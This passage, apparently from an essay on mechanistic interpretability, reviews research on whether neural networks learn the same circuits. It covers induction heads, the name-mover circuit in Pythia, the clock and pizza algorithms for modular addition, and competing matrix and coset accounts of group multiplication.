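The one-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much of this ability. Olsson and colleagues then changed the design so that each key could mix in the key of the previous token, which removes the need for the first step. With this change, one-layer models improved too, and deeper models improved earlier. This is good evidence that the two-step mechanism matters, at least in small models. When they removed induction heads from small models, much of the ability disappeared.

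"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" has only correlational evidence for large models, sometimes from as few as 15 snapshots of training. The paper acknowledges that these models might have learned something more general when induction heads formed, such as how to combine layers, and that this might have produced both induction heads and other mechanisms. It also identifies induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens, because tracing the weights is much harder in large models. Heads that do the same job clearly recur, but in large models this is better evidence for a shared function than for a shared circuit.

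*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the effects of removing attention heads from somewhat larger models. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted synthetic token sequences no better than chance. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse than before but still beat chance, so it probably had another way of doing part of the task. Removing equal numbers of other heads had little effect.

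In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) offer a partial explanation of why training keeps producing this circuit. They studied a modified transformer on a minimal version of the task and proved that training can change its weights only within a 19-dimensional space. They also found that just three of these dimensions account for the appearance of an induction head. If full-sized transformers are similarly constrained, it is less surprising that different starting points lead to the same circuit.

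### When the heads change but the algorithm stays

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked at larger circuits in the Pythia models. One of their tasks was to continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier researchers had described a circuit for this in another model, and Tigges and colleagues found much the same steps in Pythia:

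1. Induction heads and duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has appeared twice.
2. S-inhibition heads use this to steer later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads copy "Mary" to the end of the text, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of "John".

The heads that carried out these steps changed during training. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion, but the model could still do the task. In another task, choosing a later year, one head lost its role near the end of training just as another gained it.

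To check whether the algorithm had also changed, Tigges and colleagues disabled the heads expected to carry out each of its steps and compared the damage with that from disabling every head that could affect the step. The expected heads generally accounted for more than half of the damage, and for over 70% at the algorithm's last step. These shares stayed stable through the rest of training and were also high in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

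If one network can replace its own name-mover heads, two networks are unlikely to use the same ones, so comparing individual heads would miss the similarity. But the circuits also differed in their steps, since Pythia-160M's circuit had no duplicate-token heads and the larger models' circuits did. Larger models also used larger circuits. The measure tests for an algorithm the researchers already had in mind, and a share of just over 50% allows for substantial contributions from other mechanisms. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow a wider range of solutions, and that all their models come from one family trained on the same data.

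### Addition on a clock face

Modular addition is a better test of whether networks find the same algorithm, because researchers can check every possible input. It works like adding hours on a clock, where 5 hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 9 + 5 equals 2 modulo 12. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a modulus of 59, which gives 3,481 pairs of numbers. The networks learn a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each input number and score each of the 59 possible answers.

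Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found that some networks place the inputs around a circle, with the number $a$ at

$$E_a = (\cos wa,\ \sin wa), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{p}$$

Here $p$ is the modulus, and the frequency $k$ is a whole number that sets how far apart consecutive numbers are. On an ordinary clock, $p = 12$ and $k = 1$, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°.

The **clock** algorithm adds the angles. 270° + 150° = 420°, which is the same as 60°, the position of 2. The network does this by multiplying coordinates:

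$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$$

For 9 and 5 this gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the matching formula for the sine gives 0.87. The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60°. The last layer then scores each answer $c$ by $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others.

The **pizza** algorithm averages the two points instead. These are some of the pairs whose sum is 2 modulo 12:

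| Pair | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 30° | 1 |
| 0, 2 | 30° | 0.87 |
| 9, 5 | 210° | 0.5 |
| 10, 4 | none | 0 |

Apart from the last, which is at the centre, the midpoints lie on one line through the circle, at 30° in one direction and 210° in the other. Every other sum has its own line, so the lines divide the circle into slices. The network only has to find out which line the midpoint is on, and it can do this with absolute values, which a pair of ReLUs can compute. Zhong and colleagues give an example that relies on the approximation

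$$|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$$

Doubling the angle sends both 30° and 210° to 60°. For 9 and 5, their version gives the point (0.18, 0.35), which is at 63°. The nearest hour is 2, which is correct.

The last row of the table shows the method's weakness. The numbers 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is at the centre of the circle. The midpoint of 7 and 1 is also there, although their sum is different, so the midpoint alone can't identify the sum. The pizza scores equal the clock scores multiplied by $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$, which is zero for opposite numbers. An odd modulus such as 59 has no exact opposites, but near-opposites are still hard. Networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies, so that numbers far apart on one circle may be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network, its accuracy fell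 to 32.8%, but with six circles it was 100%.

This extra factor also distinguishes the two algorithms, because the score of the right answer depends on the difference between the inputs in a pizza network but hardly does in a clock network. For single circles in one pizza network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores and the clock formula explained 75%, so a fairly good fit is not enough to identify an algorithm.

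### What decides between clock and pizza

The clock algorithm needs multiplication, which attention can provide. To test whether this matters, Zhong and colleagues mixed normal attention with a fixed pattern that weights all tokens equally. Networks with mostly fixed attention learned pizzas and those with mostly normal attention learned clocks, with a fairly sharp switch between the two. Wider networks needed more normal attention to learn clocks. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention. Some networks may combine the two algorithms, using clocks on some circles and pizzas on others.

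Some networks learned other solutions. By a strict test, only 34% of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, as did about 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left these mostly unexplained. So even when the task and data are fixed, small changes in design can lead to different circuits.

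### From addition to shuffling cards

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the question to a family of tasks based on groups. A group is a set of operations in which doing one after another always has the same effect as a single operation in the set, and every operation can be undone by one in the set. Modular addition is one example. Another, called S<sub>5</sub>, consists of the 120 ways to shuffle five cards. The network receives two shuffles, $a$ and $b$, and has to name the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

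Mathematicians can represent a group by assigning a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each operation so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining operations. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the networks look up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiply them to get $\rho(ab)$, and score each possible answer $c$ by

$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big)$$

where $c^{-1}$ undoes $c$, and the trace, tr, is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when $c = ab$. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, so the clock is a special case.

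Each group has a limited number of basic representations, which can be combined to build all the others. They play the same role as the frequencies in modular addition, and a network can use any selection that solves the task. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks from 50 seeds on S<sub>5</sub>, which has six useful basic representations, and found that the selection varied. Most often a network learned two, typically the simplest and one with 4 × 4 matrices, but some learned more. Networks consistently learned the simplest first, but did not learn the others strictly in order of size. Across seven groups in all, transformers learned fewer representations than simpler networks did, despite having more parameters.

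Chughtai and colleagues distinguish strong universality, in which networks trained in similar ways have the same features and circuits, from weak universality, in which they follow the same principles but differ in the details. They conclude that their results support weak universality and count against the strong form. The possible circuits would then form a known list, a little like the periodic table Olah and colleagues had hoped for, but researchers would still have to examine each network to see which circuits it contains.

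### The same networks, read differently

This conclusion assumes that the networks multiply matrices. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on shuffles of five and six cards. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except for the simplest representation, whose matrices are single numbers.

They found neurons that test something more specific, such as whether the card in place 5 ends up in place 1. This happens if the first shuffle moves the card from place 5 to some place $i$ and the second moves it from place $i$ to place 1. The first shuffle adds −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 to the neuron's input, depending on where it sends the card. The second adds the negative of the number for the place whose card it moves to place 1. If the two places match, the numbers add up to 0, as −2 and 2 do for place 2.

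If the places don't match, the sum might be 4 or −4, but the ReLU turns −4 into zero, which looks like a match. The network therefore needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. If both neurons give zero, the card ends up in place 1. The shuffles that take a card from place 5 to place 1 form a coset, a set made by combining one fixed shuffle with every member of a smaller group within the full group. Twenty-five tests of this kind, one for each pair of starting and ending places, identify any shuffle of five cards.

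Across 128 networks trained on five cards and 100 trained on six, the inputs to the great majority of neurons hardly varied within the cosets of some subgroup. Stander and colleagues also tested the coset account by swapping the ReLU for an absolute value, so that one neuron could replace a mirrored pair. The five-card networks' accuracy stayed at 100%, and their average loss fell from about 2 × 10<sup>−6</sup> to 4 × 10<sup>−13</sup>. The coset account predicts this improvement, while the matrix account gives no reason to expect it.

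Stander and colleagues argue that most of the earlier evidence fits both accounts. For instance, they prove that scores based on the number of cosets $ab$ and $c$ share correlate with the traces in Chughtai and colleagues' formula. They could not replicate the rest, although Chughtai and colleagues had recovered the matrices $\rho(ab)$ from a network's activity almost perfectly.

The card example suggests how both observations could be correct. The answers to the 25 tests, written as ones and zeros in a 5 × 5 table, form a matrix that represents the combined shuffle. Apart from a constant part, this matrix is equivalent to the 4 × 4 representation that the networks learned most often. A researcher could therefore find the product matrix in the activity of a network that had never multiplied two matrices. The evidence about how the networks compute the answer favours the coset account, but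 Chughtai and colleagues' finding that solutions vary between runs doesn't depend on which account is right.

### One template for several algorithms

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) tried to bring these findings together in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us break some sums into smaller ones. For example, we can work out 9 + 5 modulo 12 using the factors 3 and 4. The sum, 14, leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so the answer must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. It also leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the answer must be 2, 6 or 10. Each of these sets is called a coset, and the answer is 2 because it is the only number in both.

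A prime modulus such as 59 has no factors except 1 and itself, so McCracken and colleagues introduce approximate cosets. In a network with frequency 17, the numbers 0, 7, 14 and 21 are neighbours on the circle, because 17 × 7 = 119, which is 1 modulo 59. A neuron tuned to that frequency responds almost equally to neighbours. An approximate coset is an unbroken run of neighbours, for example 52, 0, 7 and 14. Neurons with different frequencies pick out different runs that contain the right answer, and adding up their outputs identifies that answer.

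McCracken and colleagues also calculated how many frequencies this takes. If a network has $m$ frequencies chosen at random for a modulus of $n$, the right answer beats every other by more than a fraction $\delta$ of its own score, with probability at least $\rho$ (here a number, not a matrix), provided that

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

For $\delta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, five frequencies are enough for a modulus of 59, and seven for a modulus of 590. The number of frequencies in trained clock, pizza and simpler networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. In many networks with one to four layers, McCracken and colleagues could replace the first-layer neurons with fitted sine waves without reducing accuracy. The later layers of transformers needed a more complicated formula.

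On this view, clock and pizza are two ways of carrying out one abstract algorithm, much as two programs can run the same search but store their data differently. For shuffles, McCracken and colleagues side with Stander and colleagues instead of uniting the two accounts. They conjecture that networks trained on any group will use cosets or approximate cosets, but they tested only modular addition themselves.

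### The same at which level?

Whether universality holds therefore depends on the level at which we compare networks. Two networks that add modulo 59 may use different frequencies, so their weights differ. If one uses the clock algorithm and the other the pizza algorithm, they also combine the inputs with different operations. Both may still fit McCracken and colleagues' template, and at the most general level, any two networks that always give the right answer are the same. *Zoom In* claims only that "analogous" circuits form, without specifying the level of comparison. The comparison of high-low frequency detectors across vision networks was at a middle level, since it required the same kinds of input but not equal weights.

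A higher-level claim can still be false, but only if it rules out something an accurate network could do. "The network adds the numbers somehow" rules out nothing. Tigges and colleagues' description is easier to refute, because it would have counted against the description if disabling the expected heads had little effect.

McCracken and colleagues' template makes two substantial, testable predictions, that neurons' responses follow waves and that the number of waves grows slowly with the modulus. The claim that neurons respond to approximate cosets is less testable. An approximate coset can have any length, and a neuron whose response to one input follows a single wave is always active on an unbroken run of neighbours, so the claim adds little once we accept that neurons follow such waves.

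The second prediction already has an exception. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings use every available frequency, or 29 for a modulus of 59. McCracken and colleagues limit the prediction to other designs and say they don't know why these networks differ. The networks without circular embeddings are a natural place to look for exceptions to the first prediction. Their neurons might still follow waves, so they don't yet refute it, but an accurate network whose neurons didn't follow waves would count against it.

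A true high-level description may also leave out what researchers need to know. The template fits both the clock and pizza algorithms, but only the pizza algorithm has trouble adding numbers on opposite sides of a circle. To predict which sums a damaged network will get wrong, researchers have to know which algorithm it uses.
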